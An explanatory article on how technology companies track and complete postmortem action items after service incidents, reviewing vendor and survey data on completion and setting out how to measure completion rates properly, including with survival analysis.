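# Completion of postmortem action items in the technology industry

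## What is a postmortem action item, and when is it finished?

A postmortem is the written review that a technology company makes after a serious failure of one of its services. It records what happened and why, and usually ends with a list of tasks, called action items, meant to keep the failure from happening again or make it less harmful if it does. Some action items, such as correcting a setting, take an afternoon, while others occupy several teams for most of a year. The review protects customers only if people do this work after the emergency is over, when other work is waiting.

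### Incidents and severity

Engineers use "incident" to mean an unplanned event that disrupts or degrades a service, or causes harm through it, and needs a response. Examples include a website outage that affects everyone and a billing error that charges a few customers twice. Researchers sometimes define the term more narrowly. *Learning From Lessons Learned* (Sillito and Pope, 2024) counts only software failures serious enough that the system's owners held a postmortem and published a report. That definition suits a study of published reports, but it excludes incidents that companies review in private.

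Companies rank incidents by severity, usually on a numbered scale where 1 is the worst. PagerDuty, which sells software for alerting engineers, defines five levels in *Severity Levels*, for example. A SEV-1 is a critical problem, such as a security hole that exposes customers' data, that calls for a public notice and executives' attention. In a SEV-3, a minority of users may lose some function. A SEV-5 is a cosmetic fault.

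Whether anyone writes a postmortem often depends on the incident's severity ranking. PagerDuty's *What Is a Postmortem* requires one for every SEV-1 and SEV-2 incident. Atlassian, which makes the work-tracking software Jira, sets a similar threshold of severity 2 or higher in its *Incident postmortems*. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of the company's 2016 book on running large services, instead lists common triggers, including any loss of data, downtime beyond a set threshold, and a failure of the monitoring that should have raised the alarm. The same failure can therefore produce action items at one company and none at another.

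### From lessons to tasks

A postmortem is also called a post-incident review, an after-action review or a root cause analysis, among other names, but its contents vary less than its name. *Software Engineering at Google* (Henderson, 2017) describes a document with a summary, the impact, a timeline, the root causes, what worked and what didn't, and the action items, which engineers preferably file as bugs and assign to specific people. A bug in this sense is a ticket, an entry in the database where a company tracks its engineering work. Because action items are stored with the company's other engineering work, the company can count them later, and the terms for their outcomes come from bug tracking, where they were first used for other purposes.

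A postmortem can state a lesson without listing an action item for it. Sillito and Pope found 50 stated lessons in 13 published incident reports, and only 29 of the lessons came with at least one planned action. The companies may have recorded actions for the others elsewhere, and some lessons seem to have been meant only to inform later decisions. The actions also differ greatly in size. Sillito and Pope note that some were major undertakings that could easily have been several items, so two lists of the same length may represent very different amounts of work.

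### How blameless postmortems spread

Technology companies wrote postmortems before anyone called them "blameless". Google's archive goes back to 2009, according to a second chapter titled *Postmortem Culture*, in the workbook that followed its book. The blameless way of conducting the review spread over the next few years.

In 2012 John Allspaw, at one time chief technology officer of the online marketplace Etsy, described on the company's engineering blog how its staff reviewed outages without punishing the people involved. Allspaw's argument, reposted on Kitchen Soap (2013), is that engineers who expect punishment leave out details, so managers know less about how the work is really done and the conditions behind the error stay in place for the next person. Engineers who feel safe help to draw up the fixes, and they know their own error best. Allspaw drew on safety researchers such as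 Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel. Google traces blameless culture to healthcare and avionics, where mistakes can be fatal.

A case that Etsy (2016) adapted from its own meeting notes shows how examining an incident in detail can change the list of fixes. An engineer who had released a change that caused a nine-minute outage told the meeting, "I just wasn't paying attention, I guess." The group was ready to write down "engineer error" and go back to work, but the facilitator asked the engineer to go through the release step by step, with the page of test results on a screen. The page showed eight failed tests, but most people in the room, including the facilitator, read the number as zero because the small italic font put slashes through its zeros. If the meeting had stopped at the apology, the remedy would have been to pay more attention, which can never be finished, unlike changing a font.

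In July 2014, InfoQ's *Blameless Post-Mortems*, a news item for software developers, described such reviews as increasingly essential and gave Etsy, Chef and GitHub as examples. Google's 2016 chapter cites Allspaw's essay and points readers to Morgue, Etsy's free tool for storing postmortems. That same year, Etsy released a guide for people who lead these meetings and raised it with the US Digital Service, a technology team in the federal government. The guide put learning ahead of fixing. Atlassian's *What is an incident postmortem?* now credits Allspaw's "seminal piece" and counts Atlassian and Google among those who took up the approach. These accounts are good evidence that the vocabulary spread, but weaker evidence of how faithfully other companies follow the method, because they all come from people who practise or promote it.

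### Google's categories

Google's way of sorting action items has travelled too. Lunney, Lueder and Beyer (2017), in *Postmortem Action Items*, divide them into five categories, so that a plan covers quick remedies as well as slow ones:

- Investigate: find out what caused the incident, for example by analysing logs, the records that software keeps of its own activity.
- Mitigate: limit the harm. During an incident this may mean rolling back to the previous version of the software. For future incidents it may mean building a service that drops its less important results under strain and keeps running.
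- Repair: undo the damage, for example by restoring lost data.
- Detect: notice a similar failure sooner, for example by adding an alert.
- Prevent: stop that sort of failure from recurring, for example by having the software check its input before acting on it.

Lunney and colleagues point out that many teams start investigating and mitigating before they hold the postmortem. Atlassian reuses Google's categories almost word for word, but it asks what immediate actions "did we take" where Google asks what immediate actions "can we take". The change of tense affects any count of finished items, because a rollback listed in answer to Atlassian's question was complete before the list existed.

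### One outage and its five items

Suppose a company sells ferry tickets online. At 16:10 on a Friday, an engineer cuts the time the booking software waits for the card processor to respond from ten seconds to two, so that slow payments stop tying up the servers. A colleague approves the change and the automatic tests pass. At 17:30 the weekend rush begins, and the processor starts taking three or four seconds to respond. After two seconds the booking software displays a message that the payment has failed and issues no ticket, but the processor still takes the money. Many customers try again and pay twice.

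No alarm goes off, because the company's alarms go off only when a server crashes and every server is healthy. At 18:05 the support desk calls the on-call engineer to report many complaints. The engineer reads the logs, finds the pattern and restores the old setting at 18:25, fifty-five minutes after the trouble began. On Monday the finance team refunds 640 customers.

By then the company has investigated, mitigated and repaired. It ranks the incident as severity 2, which at this company requires a postmortem, and on Wednesday the people involved meet for an hour. They work out why the tests passed (the tests use a stand-in for the card processor, and the stand-in always answers at once) and why the support desk knew before the engineers did. They agree on five action items, each with an owner, the person or team responsible for carrying it out. Six months later the list looks like this:

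| Action item | Category | State after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Alert the engineer on call when more than 5% of payments fail within five minutes | Detect | Done |
| Attach a unique number to each purchase, so that the processor cannot charge for it twice | Prevent | Done in part: on the website, but not in the phone app |
| Forbid changes to settings on Fridays | Prevent | Rejected, because the rule would delay urgent repairs and the same change would have failed on any busy day |
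| Apply each change of settings to one server in a hundred first | Mitigate | Merged into a larger project to rebuild the release system |
| Make the stand-in processor as slow as the real one on a busy evening | Prevent | Left open |

Rejecting an item can be the right decision. In a note to its *Example Postmortem*, which describes an imaginary outage, Google warns that "knee-jerk" items often turn out to be too extreme or too costly. Daniel Schauenberg, an engineer at Etsy, writes in InfoQ's *Practical Postmortems at Etsy* that a change in the system can make an item obsolete before anyone carries it out. Lunney and colleagues encourage owners to close items they will never have time for, since these distract from the rest.

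The label on a rejected item may not show whether it was a bad idea or a good one that nobody had time for. The public documentation of Google's issue tracker lists separate "Won't fix" statuses for infeasible and obsolete work. But in Google's *Issue Lifecycle and Reporting Guidelines*, which cover a set of Android software libraries, "WontFix" also applies when a team cannot resolve an issue within a year because of priorities or staffing. Launchpad, the bug tracker used for the Ubuntu operating system, has a separate "Deferred" status for fixes put off to a later date.

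Merging a ticket moves its work elsewhere. Chromium's *Life of a ChromeOS Bug* explains that when someone marks a ticket as a duplicate in the tracker for Google's ChromeOS, the ticket closes and any action appears on the other report. The ferry company closed its fourth ticket the same way on the day an engineer linked it to the release project, although its servers still worked as before. The ticket will stay closed even if the company cancels the project next year.

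Google's tracker has no standard status for a partly completed item. The owner of the second item therefore has to choose between "In Progress", which doesn't show that website customers are already protected, and "Fixed", which doesn't show that the app still has a gap. Splitting the item in two would be more accurate, but it would increase the number of items from five to six.

An item left open sits in the backlog, the team's list of work that it has recorded but not scheduled. It may stay there for years, or someone may close it without doing the work. Schauenberg mentions unhelpful tickets at Etsy that were closed after a year of inactivity. A closed item may therefore have been carried out, rejected, merged or abandoned.

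### Three meanings of "finished"

The ferry company counts only the payment alert as done, and even that item has three possible completion dates. Two weeks after the meeting, an engineer finished writing the alert, a colleague approved the code, and the owner closed the ticket. The alert began to run in the fifth week, because the company updates its monitoring software once a month. In the third month, another engineer tested the alert by making a batch of payments fail on purpose, and it did not go off. It counted payments that the processor had declined but missed those that the booking software had stopped waiting for, which was the failure that had prompted the alert. The engineer corrected the rule and repeated the test, and this time the message reached the person on call.

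"Finished" can therefore mean any of these:

- The ticket is closed: someone has marked the item as no longer open.
- The change is in use: the new software is running for customers, or staff are following the new procedure.
- The change works: a test, a rehearsal or a real incident has shown that it has the intended effect.

A ticket can be closed before the change is in use, and bug trackers have long handled this gap in different ways. Under the Android guidelines, "Fixed" means fixed in the development branch, the working copy of the code. The fix may take time to reach released versions, and Google asks people not to reopen an issue for that reason. Launchpad uses "Fix Committed" for a fix that a developer has added to the code and "Fix Released" for one that is part of a new version. Google's model postmortem lists plugging a leak in the search software and deploying the updated software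 as separate action items. Both are done, but a rehearsal of the kind of failure that caused the outage is not, and the postmortem's own status is "Complete, action items in progress".

Several trackers also let teams record that a fix has been checked. In Google's, a closed issue needs no further action "except possibly verification", and a named verifier can move it from "Fixed" to "Fixed (Verified)". Teams need not use every status, so an issue without a verified label may still have been checked. At Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, a bug marked "VERIFIED" may not have been fixed, because the label means that quality assurance staff agree with its resolution, and one possible resolution is "WONTFIX".

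A change that is in use can also do harm. Schauenberg gives the example of a new alert that does not check the part of the system that matters. When it stays silent in the next incident, the engineers conclude that all is well, which leaves them worse off than if they had no alert. The ferry company had such an alert running for about two months after the ticket was closed. Its tracker recorded the closure date without any extra work. Someone had to look at the live system to learn that the alert was running, and someone had to break the payments on purpose to learn that it did not work.

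## How many action items get done?

The share of action items that technology companies complete is unknown, because nobody appears to have published a large independent study of it. Maric (2026) makes the same point in *Incident post-mortems that change nothing*, an essay on a software blog. A company can work out its own share by going through its tickets, but an outsider would need tickets from many companies, and most companies keep them private.

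Some partial evidence exists. A company that sells incident software has published how long its customers take to complete the action items they finish, and Google engineers have described the items their colleagues leave open. Executives have answered survey questions about whether they fix what went wrong. Completion rates of 30% and 15.5% also circulate online, but neither has a source that readers can check.

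### Where academic research stops

Microsoft does not appear to have published a completion rate for its repair items, as it calls action items. *Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) uses more than 40,000 incidents at Microsoft to test whether versions of GPT-3 could suggest the cause of an incident and the steps to mitigate it, but it does not examine what happened to the repair items.

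Other research on cloud incidents stops at the same point. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) divides the standard life cycle of an incident into four stages: detection, triage (judging how serious the problem is and which team should look at it), diagnosis and mitigation. Mitigation ends when the system works normally again, before most action items begin. Records organised around these stages can show how quickly engineers restored the service, but probably not whether they later added an alert they had promised.

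Sillito and Pope found 50 lessons, 29 of which (58%) came with at least one planned action. They did not track whether the companies carried out these actions, so the 58% is not a completion rate. One of the seven people they interviewed thought it unreasonable to expect a company to complete everything it plans in a postmortem.

They also describe a team at a large technology company that met for lunch in the winter of 2018, after an incident that had affected millions of users. Configuration changes kept causing incidents, and the lunch turned into a design session for a tool to manage those changes across the company. One engineer wrote up the design and sent it to management. Five years later, work on the tool had not started. The unbuilt tool might not count against the company's completion rate, because the team had finished its incident report, including the list of action items, before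 anyone thought of the tool.

### How long finished items take

The most detailed figures come from incident.io, which sells software for managing incidents and for tracking action items, which it calls follow-ups. It has published two undated analyses of its customers' records. The first is *Where does the time go after you resolve an incident?*, and the second is the *Industry benchmark report*, whose method incident.io explains in a web version, *What does good incident management look like?*

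| | *Where does the time go after you resolve an incident?* | *Industry benchmark report* |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 14,000 follow-ups | More than 100,000 incidents |
| Overall median | 7 days | Not given |
| Smaller companies | About 5 days (under 100 employees) | 10.2 days (under 250 employees) |
| Medium-sized companies | 10–15% longer than small or large ones (250–500 employees) | 10.8 days (250–999 employees) |
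| Larger companies | Not given | 12.3 days (1,000 employees or more) |
| Fastest quarter | Under 1 day | Not given |
| 75th percentile | About 3 weeks | Not given |
| Share never completed | Not given | Not given |

The second set of times is longer, but this doesn't show that customers have slowed down. In the first analysis, incident.io seems to have taken the median across all follow-ups, so customers with more follow-ups count more. In the second, it calculated a median for each customer and then took the median customer in each size group, so every customer counts equally. A few fast customers with many follow-ups could lower the first figure and barely change the second.

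The two analyses also differ on which companies are slowest. In the first, it is medium-sized companies, which incident.io says have outgrown the informality of a small team but haven't yet built the processes of a large one. In the second, it is the largest companies, those with over 1,000 employees. Both results could be correct because the analyses use different size groups, but the second makes incident.io's explanation look weaker.

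The first analysis has another problem. If companies with under 100 employees have a median of about 5 days, and the slowest group takes at most 15% longer than small companies, no group's median is much above 6 days, so the overall median cannot be 7. Perhaps incident.io defined "small" differently in the two comparisons, or used a different kind of average. Either way, the 10 to 15% figure deserves little weight.

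The spread of completion times is more useful than the comparison by size. Half of the finished follow-ups took a week or less, and a quarter took about three weeks or more. Some that took less than a day may have been small, or already under way when they were recorded. It is slightly unclear whether these fractions refer to follow-ups or users, because incident.io describes the fastest quarter as a quarter of "users" although its sample consists of follow-ups.

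Neither analysis gives the share of follow-ups that customers never completed. Both measure the time from an item's creation to its completion, which leaves out unfinished items, so the medians could be the same whether customers completed 95% of their follow-ups or 40%.

The same gap affects the benchmark that incident.io recommends in the second analysis, which is to complete follow-ups within two weeks, regardless of priority or company size. At least half of the customers in each size group already have a median below two weeks, and some of them may still have many items they will never complete. The company based its benchmarks partly on its own experience of handling incidents and building incident software, and it acknowledges that they are subjective.

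In both publications, the vendor recommends automated reminders, which its own product sends. This commercial interest is no reason to doubt the recorded times. But companies that pay for software to track their follow-ups may take them more seriously than companies that don't. If so, the industry as a whole is slower than these figures suggest.

### The items Google leaves open

In spring 2017, Lunney and colleagues at Google reported that lack of follow-up was the most common shortcoming in the thousands of postmortems the company had conducted. They added that Google's teams were "by no means perfect" at carrying out action items. Their account is credible because it is unflattering to their own company and they had no tracking tool to sell, but it gives no count or overall completion rate.

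It does contain a chart of how long action items take to close. Google prioritizes each item by the risk that, if the item is left undone, the incident will happen again with nothing to reduce its impact. The risk is high for P0, medium for P1, low for P2 and trivial for P3. If users noticed the incident, the postmortem must include at least one P0 or P1 item.

On average, engineers closed high-priority items sooner than low-priority ones. But among the items that were still open, the P1 items had been open almost as long as the P3 items. A high priority seems to get an item some early attention, but to make little difference if the item is still open once that attention fades.

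The chart cannot show how often this happens. Suppose a team creates 100 P1 items and 100 P3 items in a year, closes 97 of the P1 items within a month and closes half of the P3 items. The three open P1 items may be as old as the 50 open P3 items, although the team has dealt with nearly all of its urgent work. If 50 P1 items were still open instead of three, their average age could be the same. Some of the closed items may also never have been carried out.

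Lunney and colleagues use another chart in the article to illustrate how a team might track its progress. The team in the chart planned to complete 20 action items in 21 days and completed the last one on day 25, but they don't present this as typical of Google. Lunney's colleagues Lueder and Beyer spoke on the subject in March 2017 at SREcon, a conference for reliability engineers. In their abstract, they promised methods for getting items done despite competing priorities and limited resources, but they gave no completion rate there either.

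### What companies say they do

For *What happens when the pager goes off?* (2017), Increment, a magazine for software engineers, asked more than thirty companies how they respond to incidents. It found that they all followed nearly the same five steps, ending with a postmortem and follow-up tasks, and that none considered an incident over until every task was done.

Google was one of those companies. If its teams had applied this rule literally, every incident with an unfinished P3 item would have counted as still in progress, including those with the oldest items in Lunney and colleagues' data. More likely, the companies told Increment how their process was meant to work. Some of the people it quotes also describe a looser rule. An engineer at Spotify said each team decides how to prioritise its fixes, so some fixes may never get done. A manager at Netflix said the company considers an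 incident resolved once it has documented the outage and done the work to make sure it won't fail in the same way again, which may not require finishing every action item.

In *Accountability*, a page of its postmortem guide, PagerDuty allows 15 days for the high-priority items needed to keep a SEV-1 incident from recurring, and 30 days for items from a SEV-2 incident. The 15-day deadline is close to incident.io's two-week benchmark, but PagerDuty's deadlines are targets and don't show how quickly its engineers finished the work.

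*Incident Review and Postmortem Best Practices*, an article in the software engineering newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, surveyed more than 50 teams about how they handle incidents. Of the companies that took part, 98.5% had a process for managing incidents, though according to the article, teams that already took incidents seriously were probably more likely to reply. Most described a process in which the team captures action items during the review and adds them to its roadmap or backlog. The survey does not cover whether those items were completed.

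One respondent, Honeycomb, which makes software for observing how other software behaves, had stopped tracking action items. It had noticed that most of the items from its reviews were things its engineers were going to do anyway. It now uses the reviews to find out what people knew during the incident and what surprised them, and engineers create their own tasks as part of everyday work. Honeycomb may fix as much as a company that tracks its items carefully, but it has no completion rate to publish. It has only about 35 engineers, each with a good deal of freedom, so its experience may not show what would happen at a larger company.

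For *The Hidden Costs of Downtime* (2024), Splunk, a seller of monitoring and security software, and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 2,000 executives from the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest companies. They asked technology executives about fixing root causes, which sounds closer to completing action items. Of these executives, 63% said they always fix the root cause of an outage or slowdown, and 54% said they sometimes leave root causes unfixed on purpose. The figures add up to 117%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 17% gave contradictory answers.

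Splunk suggests some sensible reasons for leaving a root cause unfixed, such as a plan to retire the old application that failed. Even so, the contradiction shows that an executive's answer of "always" is weak evidence of how many action items get done. A team can also fix the root cause and leave the other items undone, or finish several small items without fixing the root cause.

Splunk's *The Hidden Costs of Downtime* (2026) reports that only 38% of technology executives said they always find the root cause. This doesn't establish a decline from the 63% in the 2024 survey, because finding a cause is different from fixing it. But a company can't deliberately fix a cause it hasn't found, so the 63% looks optimistic.

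### Incidents that never reach a postmortem

Completion rates for action items cover only the incidents that somebody reviewed. *The Incident Benchmark Report* from FireHydrant, another seller of incident software, analysed 53,034 incidents that the company's customers resolved between 2019 and 2022. Customers completed a retrospective, FireHydrant's word for a postmortem, for 42% of high-severity incidents and 29% of low-severity ones. A company with the same habits could report a completion rate of 100% even though more than half of its serious incidents never had a postmortem.

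FireHydrant's customers were holding more retrospectives by the end of the period. The average number per company per month rose by 236% in 2022, while high-severity incidents rose by 107% and low-severity incidents by 163%. A four-year average may therefore understate what these companies do now.

The *Industry benchmark report* gives higher figures for larger companies. At the typical customer with at least 1,000 employees, 82.3% of major and critical incidents entered the postmortem process, compared with 63.9% at medium-sized customers and 28.6% at those with fewer than 250 employees. Incident.io counted incidents that entered the process, whereas FireHydrant counted completed retrospectives, and the two companies' customers may also rank severity differently. In Splunk's 2024 survey, 42% of technology executives said their organisation always performs a postmortem. This matches FireHydrant's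 figure for serious incidents, but it is a share of executives, not incidents.

Other vendors describe the same problem without measuring it. PagerDuty's *From Incidents to Insight* (June 2026) describes an engineer who puts off writing the review until the morning and then has to deal with another priority or incident. The post, which introduces a product that drafts reviews with AI, calls this "extremely common" but gives no figure. When Atlassian announced a postmortem feature for its incident software, it reported that over 60% of teams evaluating the software wanted to improve their postmortems or the way they learn from incidents. Those teams were presumably already looking for an improvement.

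### Two completion rates without a source

Techfordev's *The Post-Mortem Nobody Learns From* says that companies complete 30% of their action items "industry-wide", and at least one other website has published the same sentence. Neither cites a study, a sample or a date, and the number has no known source. It may be a guess. Nobody has measured the whole industry, so nobody can show that 30% is wrong, but the figure has too little support to repeat.

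In grokdatum's *The Postmortem Nobody Read*, a "war story" on a technical wiki, an engineer describes going through two years of postmortems and finding that colleagues had completed 34 of 219 action items (15.5%). Eleven incidents had happened again at least once. The engineer did the review after a network failure in January was repeated in April. The January postmortem had set action items due on 15 February, but the team responsible was busy with a product launch and nobody followed up. The April failure lost 90 minutes of data and logged out 42,000 users, and correcting the payment records took five days of work.

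Unlike the 30% figure, this count has a numerator and a denominator. But the story does not identify the company, so nobody can check the count or confirm that the company exists. The totals, 219 items from 73 postmortems, come to exactly three items per postmortem, which could easily be a coincidence but could also be a sign that the example was invented. If the story is true, it describes a single company, where an engineer looked for neglected items because neglect had just caused a second outage. Companies that keep up with their action items have less reason to do such an audit or write about it.

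### How "repetitive" incidents became repeated ones

Maric notes that no rigorous study exists and instead cites a 2022 survey in which 48% of incidents were repetitive. Maric takes this to mean that nearly half of all incidents had happened before, and that people had documented them and assigned action items but didn't complete them. If that were right, the survey would be strong evidence of a low completion rate.

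The number comes from Shoreline's *2022 Market Research* (2022), for which the survey firm Dimensional Research polled more than 300 engineers, managers and executives who deal with incidents in cloud systems. The firm asked them to estimate what share of a typical on-call employee's incidents are "straightforward and repetitive to resolve", and what share are complex and require judgement. The question is about the work of resolving an incident. If a server's disk fills up every few weeks and an engineer clears it each time by deleting old files, the incident counts as straightforward and repetitive even if nobody has ever held a postmortem about it.

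The wording became shorter as the number was repeated. The press release, GlobeNewswire's *Production Operations Benchmark Survey Reveals Half of Incident Response Time Remains Toil* (2022), omits the words "to resolve". A heading in Shoreline's own report omits both "to resolve" and "straightforward". Maric's introduction later described the incidents as "repeats of problems already documented and supposedly resolved". Shoreline had a reason to draw attention to repetitive work because it sold software to automate repairs, but it did not claim that anyone had neglected an action item.

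Other averages in the same survey make Maric's reading unlikely. The average company dealt with 278 incidents a month, or more than 3,300 a year, but reported only 8.7 major incidents in the previous twelve months. Many companies require a postmortem only for severe incidents, so most of the repeated incidents probably never had an action item to complete. Even a reliable count of repeated incidents would not give a completion rate, because a company can finish an item and have the same incident again, or leave it undone and avoid a repeat by luck.

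The 48% figure is also somewhat doubtful. Respondents moved a dot along a bar from 0% (all incidents are repetitive) to 100% (all are complex). An average of 48% on that scale means that 48% of incidents are complex and 52% are repetitive, unless Shoreline reversed the answers before publishing them.

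## How should a completion rate be measured?

Suppose a team creates 100 action items on the same day. Ninety days later it has completed 40, rejected 10 and left 50 open. These tickets support at least four different percentages:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Completion rate: items carried out, as a share of all items created | 40 / 100 | 40% |
| Closure rate: items no longer open, as a share of all items created | 50 / 100 | 50% |
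| Completion among items not rejected | 40 / 90 | 44% |
| Completion among closed items | 40 / 50 | 80% |

The 80% is the least useful because it excludes the half of the list that is still open. The team could raise the 44% without doing any work, although that figure looks fairest because it doesn't count rejecting a bad idea as a failure. If the team rejected 30 of its open items, completion among items not rejected would rise to 67% and the closure rate to 80%, while the completion rate would stay at 40%.

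A rejection isn't always a considered decision. Curtis, Kasiviswanathan and Eisty (2025), in *Deciphering WONTFIX*, read 400 issues that popular GitHub projects had labelled "wontfix". The most common reason, at about 25%, was that nobody had discussed the issue. In another 9%, nobody was interested. Most of the issues were requests and bug reports from users, so the percentages may not hold for postmortem action items, but they are a good reason to report rejected items instead of dropping them from the total.

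The choice of rate matters little when rejections are rare. *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (2026) covers 15,760 issues from nf-core, a community that maintains shared software for analysing scientific data. Maintainers had closed 79.1% of them, marking 11,954 as completed, 483 as not planned and 34 as duplicates. The completion rate was therefore 75.9%, about three points below the share closed.

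### Why a short median proves little

The median time to completion for the team's 40 finished items could be 7 days. But the team has completed fewer than half of its items after 90 days, so the median for the whole list will be longer than 90 days, if half the items are ever completed. For this reason, incident.io's medians can't substitute for a completion rate.

The same thing happens in real data. Alam, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem*, studied 11,762 issues from Galaxy, another scientific software project. Closed issues took a median of about 15 days to close, and the slowest tenth of them took more than 496 days, but a third of all issues were still open.

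The same work can also rank differently on speed and closure rate, so median times alone can mislead a manager about which issues need attention. In the Galaxy study, issues about software dependencies had the highest closure rate of the nine topics (70.6%) but also the longest median time to closure (45 days). Issues about logging in and runtime errors had the shortest median (7 days), but maintainers had closed only 64.7% of them.

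### Allowing for recent items

So far all the items have been the same age. In practice a team keeps adding new ones, which it has had less time to finish. If a team has completed 60 of 100 items and then writes 100 more after a bad week, its raw share falls to 30%, even though it is working as fast as before.

Statisticians call an action item censored if it is still open when the record ends. For example, they know that an item has been open for 30 days, but not when, or whether, someone will complete it. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still well when a trial ends. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains the usual remedy, which Kaplan and Meier published in 1958. The Kaplan-Meier method includes each case in the calculation until its record ends.

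Suppose a team has 60 items that are 90 days old and 40 that are 30 days old. It completed 30 of the older items by day 30 and 6 more by day 90. It has completed 16 of the younger ones. The raw share is 52 out of 100, or 52%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate takes three steps:

1. All 100 items have a record for their first 30 days. The team completed 46 of them in that time, so 54/100 were still open.
2. Only the older items have a record after day 30. Thirty of them were open at that point, and the team completed 6 by day 90, so 24/30 stayed open.
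3. To be open at day 90, an item must have stayed open through both periods. The estimated share completed by day 90 is therefore 1 − (54/100 × 24/30) = 56.8%.

The full method repeats the multiplication for each day on which the team completes an item. If *n* items are open and under observation just before that day, and the team completes *d* of them, the method multiplies the share still open by 1 − *d*/*n*. Two periods give the same answer here because no item leaves observation partway through either one.

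The result can be checked with simple arithmetic. The team completed a fifth of the older items that were still open at day 30. If it completes the same share of the 24 younger items open now, it will complete another 4.8, and 52 + 4.8 = 56.8.

This check also reveals the main assumption, that the team will complete newer items as quickly as older ones. The team completed 50% of the older items within 30 days but only 40% of the newer ones. With so few items, the gap could easily be due to chance. But if the team has slowed down, for example because its best engineer left, the estimate is too high, and the team would do better to report the two groups separately.

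Treating rejected items as censored overstates the completion rate. The method assumes that censored items are as likely to be completed as those still under observation. This is reasonable for a recent item, but a rejected item has almost no chance of completion. Suppose the team in the first example completed 20 of its 100 items by day 30, rejected 10 that day, and completed 20 more by day 90. Censoring the rejected items gives 1 − (80/100 × 50/70) = 42.9%, although the team completed only 40%. The simplest correction is to keep rejected items in the calculation as never completed.

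Researchers already apply these methods to software. The Galaxy and nf-core studies both treat open issues as censored, but the event they measure is closure, so a rejected issue counts the same as a fixed one. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) comes closer to measuring completion because it measures when security flaws in Linux are fixed. It relies on approximate dates for when each flaw appeared. Action items are easier to measure because a company's tracker records when each one was created.

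A company that doesn't want to explain survival analysis can wait until all the items it counts have reached the same age. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, does this with its recommendations. In a 2026 letter to NASA quoted by NASA Watch, it reported that agencies had implemented 77% of the recommendations it made five years earlier, and that NASA's rate was 72%. But such a figure is slow to show a change. Five years would be far too long to wait for most action items, but 90 days or six months might be suitable.

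Two of the GAO's rates are also easy to confuse. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* gives another 77%, this time for its work since 2011 on duplicated programmes and potential savings. That rate covers recommendations of all ages and includes those that Congress and agencies had only partially addressed. Counting only those fully addressed gives 72%. The GAO publishes the counts (1,538 fully addressed and 124 partially, out of 2,148), so readers can calculate either rate.

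### What belongs in the count

These calculations all depend on a list of items, and teams differ in what they include. Sillito and Pope found 21 lessons with no planned action, and a lesson without an item can't lower a completion rate. Teams also finish some items before the list exists. In Surfing Complexity's *Why I don’t like discussing action items during incident reviews* (2024), the engineer Lorin Hochstein writes that teams in review meetings often mention several items they have already completed. If a team lists ten items, four of which it finished before the meeting, and later completes three more, its rate is 70% counting the early ones and 50% excluding them. Either rate is defensible, since the early fixes may be the most valuable, but only the 50% shows what happened after the meeting.

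A completion rate also leaves out incidents that nobody reviewed. *What does good incident management look like?* recommends that larger companies complete postmortems for 80% of major and critical incidents, so a company that met this target could still be leaving out one in five of them. Companies should therefore report the share of incidents reviewed alongside the completion rate.

A plain rate also gives every item the same weight. Suppose 20 of the 100 items deal with a high risk of another outage and 80 with a low one. A team that completes all 20 high-risk items and 20 others has a rate of 40%, and so does a team that completes 2 high-risk items and 38 others. Counting each high-risk item five times would change their rates to 67% and 27%, but the choice of five over three or ten is arbitrary. Reporting separate rates for high-risk items and the rest is clearer, using priorities that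 the team set when it created the items, before it knew which ones would be late.

Someone also has to decide when an item counts as done. Three weeks after the ferry company's meeting, the payment alert would count if "done" meant that its ticket was closed, but not if it meant that the alert was in use.

*Characterizing Issue Management in Runtime Systems* (2023) found that 30% of 97,403 closed issues in open-source projects had been closed by the person who opened them. Someone who reports a fault has a reason to check that it is gone, but the owner of an action item has a reason to get it off the list and may be the only person who looks at it again.

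Lunney and colleagues advise teams to word each item so that it is clear when the work is finished, which leaves less to the owner's judgement. They would replace "Make sure engineer checks that database schema can be parsed before updating", which has no clear end point, with an automated check, which is finished once it exists. A company can also ask someone other than the owner to test a random sample of the items marked complete. If a team says it has completed 40 of 100 items, and 15 of 20 sampled fixes work, the share of all items with a working fix is probably nearer 30% than 40%.

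### What happens when the rate becomes a target

Brent Chapman, a consultant on incident management, argues in Great Circle's *The incident metrics mirage* (2026) that incident metrics stop being useful once managers turn them into targets, an example of Goodhart's law. People look for ways to reach the target, and Chapman believes that ways that improve only the number tend to prevail over time against ways that also improve the service. If the target is a completion rate, people write easy action items instead of hard ones. The ferry company could promise to add a paragraph about slow payments to the staff handbook instead of making its stand-in processor behave like the real one.

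Splitting finished items can also raise the completion rate. A team that has completed 5 of 10 items can divide a finished item into six tickets and then have 10 of 15, or 67%. Closing tickets early is even easier. An owner with a Friday deadline can mark an alert as done when the code is written, then postpone the testing or leave it undone.

Chapman gives no data on how often teams do such things, and argues from experience and from what people can be expected to do under pressure. The number of action items can also change a good deal when nobody is trying to reach a target. In other posts, Great Circle reports that teams write fewer and better items if they wait a day or so after discussing the incident, and warns that reviews drafted by AI already include action items. A company that started using AI to draft reviews might see its completion rate fall because the software suggested more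 work than anyone wanted to do.

Chapman would set targets only for things that teams control and that vary little between incidents. Fire departments, for example, set targets for how quickly a crew leaves the station, but not for how long it takes to put out the fire. Some action items take much more work than others, so a single deadline or completion rate for all of them makes little sense.

Will Larson, who has worked with several growing companies on their incident programmes, raises a related objection in *Incident response, programs and you(r startup)*. Larson describes "incident lawyers", staff who focus so much on enforcing the process that they stop asking whether it works. Larson advises against goals for ticket completion, and says that measures of compliance are linked to reliability "by definition rather than by results". Larson also notes that large incident programmes produce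 more work than a company can sensibly pay for, and that the same fixes are often proposed after every incident. A rate well below 100% may therefore reflect sensible choices, and one neglected fix may be counted several times.

The argument for measuring anyway is that an uncounted backlog is worse. Lunney and colleagues write that a company that leaves its items open implicitly agrees to suffer the same outage again. Google noticed how long some urgent items had stayed open only because it had kept count, and it used the data to draw attention to unfinished work. Lunney and colleagues also suggest plotting the number of items created and closed each day. If the gap between the two lines keeps widening, the team can see that it is promising more than it delivers, even without a target.

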